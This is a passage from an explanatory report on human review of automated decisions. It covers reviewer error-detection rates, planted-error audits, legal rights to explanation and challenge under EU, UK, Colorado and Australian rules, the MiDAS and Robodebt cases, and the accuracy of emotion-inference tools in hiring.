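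Reviewers' behaviour also changes over time. Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for the same kind of clot. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The falling rejection rate could mean either that the radiologists learned when the tool was reliable or that they became less careful as their workload grew.

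### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, thinks governments should stop treating human review as the main safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require a human to oversee public-sector algorithms. Drawing on experiments much like the ones above, Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He also argues that if reviewers do not catch the errors, requiring a reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. Officials can approve a tool they would otherwise have hesitated over, because someone will be checking it, and the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer when the tool does harm.

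Some evidence suggests that a reviewer's presence reassures people. Sele and Chugunova's students chose the model over an equally accurate human 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Their adjustments made the estimates worse. In-Mind reports that the public also feels more comfortable with AI decisions when a human is involved. It warns that patients may trust DocBot's diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if her approval did not make it more accurate.

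Green proposed "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that any human review it plans will work. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after a democratic process had approved it. The burden of proof would move from the claimant, who now has to show that a particular output was wrong, to the agency that wants to buy the tool.

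Reviewers can catch errors when they have training and a good source of information besides the output. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County and the Northwell radiologists had both. The workers caught many scores that were too low, and the radiologists corrected hundreds of errors. These cases don't show that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers, because most of the policies he criticises guarantee neither condition. His proposal also leaves room for reviewers like these, since an agency could present evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

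Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a human. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several others, including dignity and accountability. A policy that fails at accuracy might still achieve these, but that needs evidence too. For example, a doctor who cannot explain DocBot's diagnosis gives the patient no more explanation than DocBot did.

The argument about legitimacy depends on what agencies would do without the rule. If they would refuse to buy a bad tool without a human to check it, the rule helps bad tools get adopted. If budget cuts would push them to buy it anyway, removing the reviewer would leave claimants with the same tool and nobody to catch even 40% of its mistakes. The experiment with students cannot show which they would do, because a student choosing a source of advice faces very different pressures from a ministry buying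 software.

Approval in advance cannot catch a fault that appears later, like the one in Allegheny's scores. Officials can also end up filling in the approval form the same way each time, much as a recruiter clicks "reject". A private hotel has no public body to approve its plans, but it can still adopt the most practical part of Green's proposal, which is to check, before relying on its reviewers, whether they catch errors.

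### Planting errors

The employer can't work out *d* from ordinary records, because it doesn't know which outputs were wrong. To measure *d*, it can create some cases where it does know. Airports already test their security staff this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

The hotel could ask three experienced managers to judge a set of old applications separately, without seeing the scores. It would keep the files on which all three agreed, change the names, and give some files the wrong score, such as a red bar for a strong candidate. It would then put these files in the recruiter's normal queue. The hotel should also include files with correct scores. Otherwise the test will measure only *d*, and a recruiter who overrides every score will get a perfect result.

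The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones. Goulas and colleagues built theirs with a group that included three educators, then checked them against the errors that ChatGPT-4o made on the same kind of exercise. Their results, and those of Sele and Chugunova, suggest that reviewers may handle errors differently depending on whether they are harsh or lenient, and large or small, so the set should include all of these. The hotel should also plant errors sparingly, because a recruiter who sees a suspicious file every ten minutes will be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how much she catches.

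It seems fair to tell recruiters that planted files exist without saying which they are. Someone also has to remove these files from the queue before the hotel invites an invented applicant to interview.

Suppose the recruiter corrects 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%. The standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50, which is about 0.069. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points either way, so her true detection rate could plausibly lie between 26% and 54%.

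That range is too wide to tell the hotel whether she catches the 45% of errors she needs to break even. If her true rate is 26%, the final error rate is 11.9%, and she is doing harm. If it is 54%, the final error rate is 9.1%, and she is helping. More planted errors narrow the range:

| Planted errors | Corrected | Plausible range for *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 26% to 54% |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% |
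| 370 | 148 | 35% to 45% |

Few recruiters will see 370 planted files in a year, so a small employer may have to pool results from several recruiters or spread the test over a long period. If five recruiters see ten planted errors each, the pooled results show roughly how well the hotel's process works, but the hotel shouldn't promote or discipline anyone based on ten files.

How often reviewers wrongly change correct outputs is just as important, and measuring it takes at least as many files. If the recruiter makes no wrong changes to 50 correctly scored files, her true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Since nine in ten of the tool's outputs are correct, a 6% rate would add more than five percentage points to the final error rate.

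### Reading a sample blind

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, the hotel can draw a random sample of real decisions and have a second person judge each file without seeing the score or the first recruiter's decision. A third person then settles any disagreements. The study of the 3,316 patients' scans used a similar method, in which two readers independently assessed each finding on which the algorithm and the report differed, and a senior radiologist decided when they disagreed.

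The sample has to include cases where the recruiter accepted the score, even though the overrides are fewer and look riskier. In the example at the start of this section, the recruiter accepted 915 outputs, and 60 of them were wrong. Checking only her 85 overrides would find none of those 60, while a random sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain six or seven.

A second reader can be wrong too. If both recruiters undervalue experience from abroad, they will both underrate a good candidate who has it. Later job performance is an independent check, but only on the people the hotel hired. The bail researchers had the same problem with detained defendants, but they could use the random assignment of cases, which the hotel doesn't have.

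### Logs and results by group

A decision log is the cheapest of these methods, and many organisations already have part of one. A useful log records the output, the recruiter's provisional judgement, her final decision and reasons, which documents she opened and how long she spent on them. It is mainly useful for identifying reviews that did not happen. If the recruiter rejected 200 red candidates and opened 12 of their recordings, the log shows without a statistical test that she did not review most of the recordings. If she opened most of them, that is weaker evidence that she reviewed them, because a recording can play while she answers her email.

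Override logs are more informative when reviewers are also tested with planted errors. Suppose the hotel's override rate falls from 30% to 12% over two years, as the radiologists' rejection rate did. If the recruiters still catch as many planted errors as before and now override fewer correct outputs, they have learned when to trust the tool. If they catch fewer planted errors, they have probably stopped checking the outputs.

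The hotel should also work out *d* and *f* separately for different groups of applicants. A recruiter who catches 40% of errors overall might catch 45% of those that affect native English speakers and only 20% of those that affect everyone else. With 50 planted errors, that might mean catching 18 out of 40 in the larger group and 2 out of 10 in the smaller one. The plausible range for 2 out of 10 runs from about 3% to 56%, so the gap could easily be chance. An employer needs to plant extra errors for smaller groups to get a useful estimate for them.

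The hotel can also plant the same file twice under different names, and give each copy to a different recruiter with the same wrongly low score. If recruiters overrule the low score more often when the applicant has an English name, the hotel has found selective adherence among its staff. Wilson and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. To detect the problem they found, the hotel also needs to compare how often each group would reach the interview stage on the tool's recommendations alone with how often it does after review. If the tool favours one group and the recruiters' choices favour it equally, the recruiters are passing the bias on, even if every shortlist looks reasonable.

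The right fix depends on why a reviewer does badly. A recruiter who misses planted errors because she has 28.8 seconds per file needs more time, and one who notices them but lets them stand needs protection from whoever sets her targets. If a recruiter has enough time and protection but still can't tell good scores from bad ones, the hotel can improve what she sees, or ask her to override a score only when she can point to a fact the tool lacked.

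Training may help, although a general warning probably won't do much. "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," Megalokonomou told Monash Business School, and her team is developing a course that shows teachers how and when their judgement tends to fail. Planted errors could show the hotel's recruiter something similar if a manager goes through the ones she missed with her. If she still misses most of them a few months later, the hotel should stop telling applicants that a person checks for the tool's mistakes, and should reconsider whether to let the tool reject anyone.

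## The affected person's right to an explanation and a challenge

If the hotel's recruiter misses one of the tool's errors, the rejected applicant is the only other person with much reason to look for it. To get the rejection reversed, she has to find out that software scored her, learn why she scored badly, correct any wrong data, give her side, reach a reviewer who can change the outcome, and get a new decision while the hotel still has a job to offer. If the hotel refuses, she can try a regulator or a court, but most applicants will probably give up long before that.

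### Finding out about the software

A hotel that thinks its recruiter makes the hiring decisions will probably not tell applicants about the automated tool it uses, and few people challenge a tool they have never heard of. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data said they used automated decision-making, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The regulator notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support because a human stays involved, but its recruitment study suggests that some of these classifications are wrong.

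A notice can also come too early. An applicant may see a line in a privacy policy weeks before she records her answers, but that line doesn't tell her that the tool later marked her red. And someone who knows about the tool may not know that she can object to it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that nearly two in five people in a survey for the Dutch data protection authority (AP) didn't know about their right to human intervention.

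### Reasons, and the secrets behind them

The leading EU judgment on reasons arose after a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the rating. Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the rating that had lost her the contract.

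The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how they led to the result, because otherwise she cannot contest it. The company has to explain its system even if it is complicated. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation is not enough, because she could not follow either.

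The judges also ruled that a company may not refuse to answer simply by claiming secrecy. It must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

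An explanation can be clear and still be false, as CK's apparently was. An expert in the Vienna proceedings proposed that the company disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Anyone with that list could test whether the stated rule produced the scores. But the list contains data about other people, so the EU judges let the authority or national court decide how much CK should see. An applicant who has only a letter from the hotel can't test its explanation this way.

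### Models that nobody can explain

Some systems are so complex that the organisation using them cannot say why they reached a result. The AP addressed this problem in draft guidance published on 21 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The guidance sorts models by how easily people can follow them. With a small decision tree, an employee can trace each step from the data to the outcome. With a larger model, analysts can sometimes estimate how much each factor contributed, or work out which changes to the data would have led to a different outcome.

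The AP has found no technique that sufficiently explains the most opaque models, so it tells organisations to work out whether they can explain a model's decisions before they start using it (PPC Land, *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, 2026). It also rejects the shortcut of asking a language model to explain its own output. A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 can add that 3 times 3 is 9, but this explanation has the same weakness as the rationales that some tools show to reviewers.

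A law firm's article on Mondaq calls this one of the strictest positions so far, and reads the draft as suggesting that lawful automated decisions by an opaque language model may be practically impossible. The article argues that the law does not require a perfect reconstruction of every computation. An organisation can still describe the data, the policy it applied, the model version and how it tested the model. That description would help a regulator inspect the system, but it would not help the hotel applicant much because every rejected candidate would receive the same one.

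The AP allows an organisation to shorten an explanation to protect a genuine trade secret or prevent a concrete, demonstrable risk of manipulation. The organisation must then say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person how to complain. The AP planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

### Reasons when a human decided

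The right to an explanation in CK covers only solely automated decisions. If the hotel's recruiter did assess the application, the applicant may have no right under the GDPR to an explanation of the tool's part in her rejection. Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills some of this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the act, which include recruitment tools, and the person believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice.

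AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the European Commission's original proposal for the act contained no rights of this kind for affected people. Lawmakers later added a narrow one, which applies only where EU law does not already provide it and does not include a right to a new decision. The applicant could learn that she lost the interview because of a "low enthusiasm" label and still need another law to object under. She probably cannot use Article 86 before 2 December 2027, because the EU has postponed the act's rules for these systems until then.

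### A useless letter and a useful one

Suppose the hotel writes: "We carefully considered your application. Our technology may take into account a range of factors, including communication style." The applicant can't tell whether the tool assessed her face, her voice or her CV, or whether communication style affected her result. In a ruling cited by the AP, an Amsterdam court found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation.

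More technical detail does not necessarily improve an explanation. In the AP's example of a bad explanation, a lender tells an applicant that it rejected him because he "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the better version, the lender says that the amount he asked to borrow had the greatest effect on the decision, so he knows that he might have been approved for a smaller loan.

A useful letter to the hotel applicant might read as follows, with invented figures: "You scored 41 and needed 55 for an interview. The tool took off 20 points because it measured little variation in the pitch of your voice, which it labels 'low enthusiasm'. It could not process two minutes of your third answer. Without the deduction you would have scored 61, and we would have invited you. We did not consider your reference. If you think we are wrong, you can reply by Friday with anything you want us to look at. Our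 operations manager, who can change the decision, will review it before we fill the job."

She can act on nearly every line of this letter. She can say that her microphone was faulty, ask the manager to listen to the third answer, send the reference again, or argue that a steady voice is no disadvantage at a reception desk. The hotel may be embarrassed to admit in a letter that it rejected someone for the pitch of her voice.

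Explanations of what would have changed the result can also expose discrimination. The AP describes a case in which an automated system rejected a Finnish man's loan application. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. But an organisation can choose which change to mention. If a higher income would also have got him the loan, the lender could truthfully have told him only that.

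Applicants often see less than the employer does. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes online job assessments that show the employer more detailed results than they show the candidate, and says that a candidate who cannot see those results will find it difficult or impossible to defend herself against them. The hotel could avoid this by including the tool's full report on the applicant with its letter.

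### Correcting the data and answering the decision

Once the applicant knows what data the tool used, she can try to correct it. EU and UK law give people a right to have wrong personal data corrected, and the judges in CK's case said that people are given access to their data partly so that they can use that right. Correction works well for a wrong date of birth or a missing job, but less well for a label like "low enthusiasm", because the hotel can reply that the label correctly records the tool's output.

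Colorado has settled that question in the organisations' favour. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law on 14 May 2026 and covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. It lets people correct factual errors in their personal data after an adverse decision, but it does not require organisations to correct opinions, predictions or scores. A Colorado applicant could therefore correct the length of her last job but not the label or the red score. Correcting a fact helps her only if somebody then looks at the decision again.

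The applicant also needs a chance to make *representations*, which means giving her own view of the decision and any facts the organisation missed. The ICO's draft guidance says that organisations should explain how to do this when they send the decision. The ICO expects people who are given good reasons to send shorter and more relevant replies. If the hotel sends the vague letter, the applicant has to guess the problem and may send three references when the trouble was her microphone. She would also be unable to explain the problem if the reply form had no room for attachments and only a drop-down list that left out "my microphone was broken".

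### Getting a reviewer and a new decision

Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires organisations to let people obtain human intervention and contest the decision. It sets no standards for the review, so details such as the usual one-month limit and the reviewer's duty to consider whatever the person adds come from the ICO's draft. An organisation that needs longer must tell the person why within the first month.

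Article 11 of the EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who work through apps. A platform must explain any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it. It must give written reasons for suspending an account or refusing pay, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

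Colorado's act defines the review more fully than either of the European rules. The reviewer must consider relevant, available primary evidence, must understand the system's limits and the main factors behind the output, and must not "default to the system output". But an organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The hotel could argue that reviewing rejections for a low-paid job isn't commercially reasonable, and the act doesn't define how much expense is reasonable. The state's attorney general must issue rules on the review by 1 January 2027, which may settle this.

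| | UK Article 22C | Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions it covers | Significant and solely automated | Made or supported by an automated system | Adverse, where the output had more than a trivial influence |
| Who reviews | A human at the organisation | The platform, with a trained contact person to discuss the case | A trained person whom the organisation chooses and who can override |
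| New evidence | The person can submit it, and the ICO's draft tells the reviewer to consider it | The worker can discuss the facts with the contact person | The reviewer must consider available evidence, but the act gives no express right to add more |
| Effect suspended during review | No | No | No |
| Reasons | Information about the decision, which the ICO reads as the factors in this case | An explanation, and written reasons for the most serious decisions | A plain description of the decision and the system's role |
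| Time limit | One month, or three | Two weeks | 30 days for the description, none for the review |

Colorado's law and the platform directive both apply even if a human made the original decision, so an organisation gains nothing under them by pretending that one did. But in Colorado, the organisation can choose any trained person with authority as the reviewer, including the recruiter who originally rejected the applicant, and she might well defend her own decision.

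Colorado also requires the reviewer to have access to the main factors behind the output, but the notice to the applicant has to describe only the decision and the system's role. The hotel could comply by telling her that a scoring tool contributed to her rejection. She can ask for the tool's name, version, developer and types of input data, but these would not tell her that her voice sounded flat.

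None of the three rules stops the decision from taking effect during the review. A driver who gets his account suspension overturned after two weeks has still lost two weeks' fares, although the directive may entitle him to compensation. The hotel applicant is worse off because somebody else may have taken the job by then. Article 22C has no rule for that case, but the hotel can reduce this risk by sending rejections early and reviewing any replies before it offers anyone the job.

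Australia's new rule does much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations that use computer programs to make significant decisions, or to inform them substantially and directly, must say in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions and personal information are involved. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) explains that the rule can cover scores, recommendations and even spreadsheets, so it applies to many decisions that humans formally make. But it does not entitle the applicant to reasons for her rejection or to a reviewer. A hotel could comply by including a paragraph about recruitment software in its privacy policy and still refuse to discuss her score. The Australian privacy regulator would, however, like policies to help people ask for more information and challenge decisions.

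### Taking it to a regulator or a court

If the organisation refuses to reconsider, most people give up because outside help is too expensive and slow. In a dispute that began over a phone contract, CK won a final decision from an Austrian court in October 2019. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, but the city refused on the grounds that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the decision. She had to go to court again, and the EU judgment came more than five years after her first win. The case then went back to Vienna.

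In Colorado, people cannot sue under the new act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature assumed that enforcement would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee and set aside $46,190 for the first year, which is very little for a law that covers hiring, housing, lending and public benefits. People can still sue under other laws, such as those against discrimination, but they would have to show more than a careless review.

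### How often people challenge, and win

The best recent figures on challenges come from American health insurance. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million requests to approve care in advance and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). These figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

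It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of denials are wrong. But, as with the 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit, the people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, sicker relatives or more persistent doctors than the rest. Out of every 1,000 denials, patients appeal about 115 and win about 93 times. The total number of wrong denials depends on the other 885, which nobody has checked:

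| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 93 |
| 10% | 181 |
| 50% | 535 |
| 80.7%, the same as for appeals | 807 |

The same success rate is therefore consistent with an overall error rate of 9% or 81%. Even the 9% is uncertain, because a reversal does not prove that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the right documents, in which case the insurer may have decided correctly based on the information it had.

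The trend in appeals gives some reason to suspect that many wrong denials go unchallenged. Patients appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials every year. If earlier patients had appealed nearly all the wrong denials, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. However, the change in the appeal rate is small, and the types of care patients requested may also have changed.

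Success rates also vary between insurers, from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, only 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022. These differences may come from insurers' methods, the kinds of care involved or how readily people appeal, and the success rates alone don't show how much each contributes.

To find the real error rate, an insurer would have to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, and the hotel would have to do the same with its rejections. If 1,000 people apply and three complain, the hotel learns about only three applications from the complaints. The other applicants may agree with the tool, or they may never have known about it.

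### When the person has to prove the computer wrong

A right to challenge can make things worse if the organisation uses it as an excuse to decide first and check later, as happened with two government systems to people who had claimed benefits.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When the system found a mismatch between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could automatically find fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits. The state demanded repayment of the supposed overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

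The state later reviewed the fraud findings. Of 40,195 that the system had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which a human had played some part, 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. The lower error rate in the second group is some evidence that the staff helped, although they may simply have handled clearer cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Her yearly income was A$26,000, so averaging gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The scheme then treated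 her reports as false and raised a debt against her.

Before Robodebt, officials often asked the employer for wage records if the figures did not match. Under the scheme, recipients were instead told to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. Someone who had thrown away her payslips, or whose employer had closed, might have no way to do so. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

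Some recipients challenged their debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that income averaging was not a legal basis for the debts. An appeal by the department would have put the question before a higher court, but the department did not appeal and continued to average other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not use them.

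Australia's new disclosure duty would not have prevented this. The department could have written in its privacy policy that it used a computer program to compare tax and benefit records, and the debts would still have been false. Recipients needed a rule that the department must have evidence of a debt before demanding payment. They also needed a rule that a successful challenge to the method must help everyone the department had used it on.

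The same problem could arise at the hotel without anyone intending it. If the operations manager responds to the applicant's complaint by asking for proof that the label is wrong, the applicant has to show that she was enthusiastic on the day she recorded her answers, and she has no document that would prove it. A fair reviewer would ask what evidence the hotel has that she would be bad at the job, and would change the decision if the label were the only evidence.

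### The argument over a right to contest

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American legal scholars, made the fullest case for such a right in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). American proposals at the time mostly relied on testing systems and assessing their risks before use. Kaminski and Urban supported this but argued that people also need an individual right to challenge decisions, based on the long tradition of due process. A system that works well on average may still misjudge the applicant with the broken microphone, who has information that the developers could not have had. They also argue that a hearing respects the person and makes the organisation's power over her more legitimate.

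Rights to contest a decision differ in two ways. The law can set precise rules, with forms and deadlines, or broad standards that leave the organisation to design the process. It can also guarantee only a procedure, or specify grounds on which the person is entitled to win. Article 22C is mostly a broad procedural standard. An applicant can demand a reviewer, but the article doesn't say when the reviewer must find in her favour. This is a serious weakness in hiring, because employers are usually free to choose whom they want. A reviewer could listen carefully to an applicant, agree that the system had labelled her wrongly and still prefer somebody else.

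Businesses object to the cost of reviewing challenges. If 1,000 people apply to the hotel and those it rejects challenge as often as Medicare Advantage patients do, it might receive about 115 requests. At an hour each, the reviews would take more than 14 eight-hour days, which is a lot for one vacancy. But patients have far more at stake than most job applicants, and doctors often help them appeal, so the hotel would probably receive fewer requests. It can also reduce the number by giving better reasons, as the ICO suggests, because an applicant who lacked a compulsory licence will see that she has no case. If the hotel still receives many strong challenges, the expense comes from using a bad tool.

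The risk that people will game a disclosed rule is a stronger argument for secrecy in some settings than in others. A bank has good reason to keep secret exactly which pattern of payments triggers a fraud alert, because criminals would avoid that pattern. If the hotel reveals that its hiring tool rewards varied vocal pitch, applicants will vary their pitch, but a criterion they can meet by changing their tone of voice for ten minutes was never a good test of how they would treat guests. A requirement for two years' experience remains useful after disclosure, because the only honest way to meet it is to work for two years.

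Exceptions for fraud can go too far, because a false accusation of fraud is one of the decisions people most need to contest. Colorado's act excludes many activities that involve fraud-prevention technology. A benefits agency might argue that this exception covers a system like MiDAS. If the attorney general and the courts agreed, the people the system accused would have no right to review under the act.

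The hardest objection to answer is that some people are better able to use the right than others. People with time, confidence, good English or a lawyer are more likely to challenge a decision, so an organisation that corrects errors only after a complaint will correct more of the errors that affect them. The right could then widen the gap between applicants who were equally wronged. It may also make the organisation look fair, because anyone who asks can have a human review.

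Kaminski and Urban answer partly that individual challenges should supplement, not replace, regulation of the whole system. The platform directive moves in this direction. Workers' representatives can request a review on a worker's behalf where national law allows it, and a platform that finds an infringement must take steps to prevent it from happening again, which can include changing the system or ceasing to use it. The ICO also wants organisations to monitor how often reviewers reverse decisions after a challenge, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. If the hotel applicant wins because the tool scores people with weak microphones as unenthusiastic, the hotel should check its other recordings for the same fault and reconsider the applicants affected, including those who did not challenge the decision.

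## How emotion inference works and how accurate it is

If the hotel agrees to reconsider the applicant's rejection, the operations manager may want to check whether "low enthusiasm" was correct. There is no document to check the label against, so the manager would have to find out what the tool measured, how that measurement came to be called "low enthusiasm", and whether the applicant's mood during a recorded interview is related to how she would treat guests.

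### From a recording to a label

Emotion inference starts with a signal, such as a video of a face, a recording of a voice, a heart-rate reading or a written message. Software reduces the signal to *features*, which are measurements a model can use. For a voice, they include pitch, loudness and speed. For a face, they are often *action units*, the small movements listed in the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, and action unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips. A model trained on examples that people have labelled then turns the features into a word such as "anger", usually with a confidence value.

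*AI-Augmented Recruitment Interviews* (Jaworski, Makowski and Pondel, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind for job interviews. A neural network finds 68 points around the applicant's eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. The software fits a three-dimensional model of a face to these points and estimates how active each action unit is from moment to moment. Another network uses the results to classify the emotion. For some outputs, including stress, the system needs up to 20 seconds of video and then at most three seconds of computation.

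The confidence value is easy to misread. Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, tested a workplace tool whose model learned from faces labelled by crowds of online workers. When workers disagreed about a face, the training method kept the split, so a face could be labelled 75% fear and 25% anger. A model trained this way predicts how such workers would label a face. A confidence of 0.75 for "fear" therefore means roughly that three in four of them would call the face fearful, not that there is a 75% chance the person is afraid. The tool calculates "neutral" as the probability left after seven other emotions, so a neutral reading means only that it detected little of the other seven.

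General-purpose language models that accept images and sound can now infer emotion without a dedicated classifier. A recruiter can give one a recording, ask how the applicant seems, and get a paragraph in reply. The model provides no action-unit readings for a reviewer to check. If the recruiter asks how certain the answer is, the model generates a number the same way it generated the paragraph. An employer may therefore be using emotion inference without having bought an emotion product, and without anyone having tested the inference for the employer's purposes.

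### What "85%" measures

Jaworski and colleagues tried their prototype on 75 people in simulated recruitment interviews and compared its outputs with one expert observer's ratings. The outputs matched the ratings in 85% of cases for emotion, 80% for stress, 60% for responsiveness to the interviewer's prompts, and 55% for "microexpressions" (very brief facial movements).

The first figure measures how often the software agreed with one expert, though a salesperson could easily shorten it to "85% accurate". If both mistook a nervous participant for a bored one, the comparison counted that as a success. A second expert might have disagreed with the first. If the expert had rated 85% of participants as cheerful, a program that always answered "cheerful" would also have scored 85%. The rate of agreement is itself imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points either way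 if each participant supplied one comparison.

Two of the three researchers work at Shen.AI, a company with an interest in the technology, but their claims are cautious. They describe the figures as measures of agreement and say the results do not show that the system can predict who will do well in a job. They also advise against using it alone or for high-stakes selection.

A difficulty in most training and testing of emotion inference software is that somebody has to decide what the right answer is. *Says Who?*, a study of software that detects students' emotions, lists three usual sources: students' own reports, classroom observations, and sensor recordings that people label afterwards. The last two rely on what an onlooker perceived.

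Asking people how they feel is an obvious improvement, but it is also imperfect. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that people can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and that some have trouble putting feelings into words. They also found no bodily or brain measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another, although they allow that current instruments may be too crude. For example, skin conductance, which rises with sweating, can go up, go down or stay the same when people are angry, and it also rises in other emotions. An employer's sensor could therefore measure a worker's heart rate perfectly without showing whether she was nervous, angry or had just climbed the stairs.

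### Three inferences in one label

The hotel's tool has to make three inferences to get from the applicant's recording to her rejection. Each inference needs its own evidence, although people often discuss the accuracy of emotion inference as if it were a single number.

| Inference | At the hotel | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From movement to expression | A still face and level voice become "looks unenthusiastic" | The webcam or microphone distorts the signal |
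| From expression to feeling | "Looks unenthusiastic" becomes "is unenthusiastic" | She is nervous or concentrating on the question |
| From feeling to conduct | "Is unenthusiastic" becomes "would be a poor receptionist" | She dislikes recorded interviews but likes guests |

Engineers have made the most progress on the first step. Barrett and colleagues report that software agrees with expert FACS coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit laboratory images of posed faces looking straight at the camera. In a 2017 competition, 38 algorithms trained on a million images coded photographs from everyday life with less than 83% accuracy. Even that figure can overstate performance, because if a facial movement appears in one image in ten, a program that never reports it is right 90% of the time. A stricter measure, F1, combines the share of reported movements that are real with the share of real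 movements that are reported. It runs from zero to one, and the algorithms scored below 0.65.

Newer systems are probably better, but home recordings remain difficult. Jaworski and colleagues compared their video measurements with electrical readings from facial muscles and found that video detected medium and large movements, while the smallest were near its detection limit. They warn that dropped frames, compressed video and an unsteady camera can affect the results.

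Software can measure a movement correctly and still infer the wrong emotion from it. One worker in the study by Kaur and colleagues found that the tool kept labeling their yawns as surprise, since both involve an open mouth and raised eyebrows. Another attributed many "anger" readings to being short and sitting far from the screen, which meant looking up at it all day.

The third step gets the least attention. Even a correct reading of someone's feelings covers only a few minutes of one day, but an employer wants to know how that person will behave over months. Jaworski and colleagues say their outputs are not valid measures of lasting interpersonal skill or personality.

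### The dispute over faces

The second step, from expression to feeling, has divided psychologists for decades. Ekman argued from cross-cultural research that people everywhere recognise the facial expressions of certain "basic" emotions. *From seeing to showing* lists these as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. In this tradition, each emotion has a typical face, and real expressions vary around it. People may hide or exaggerate an expression to suit the occasion, but the typical face is still supposed to be a good guide to the feeling.

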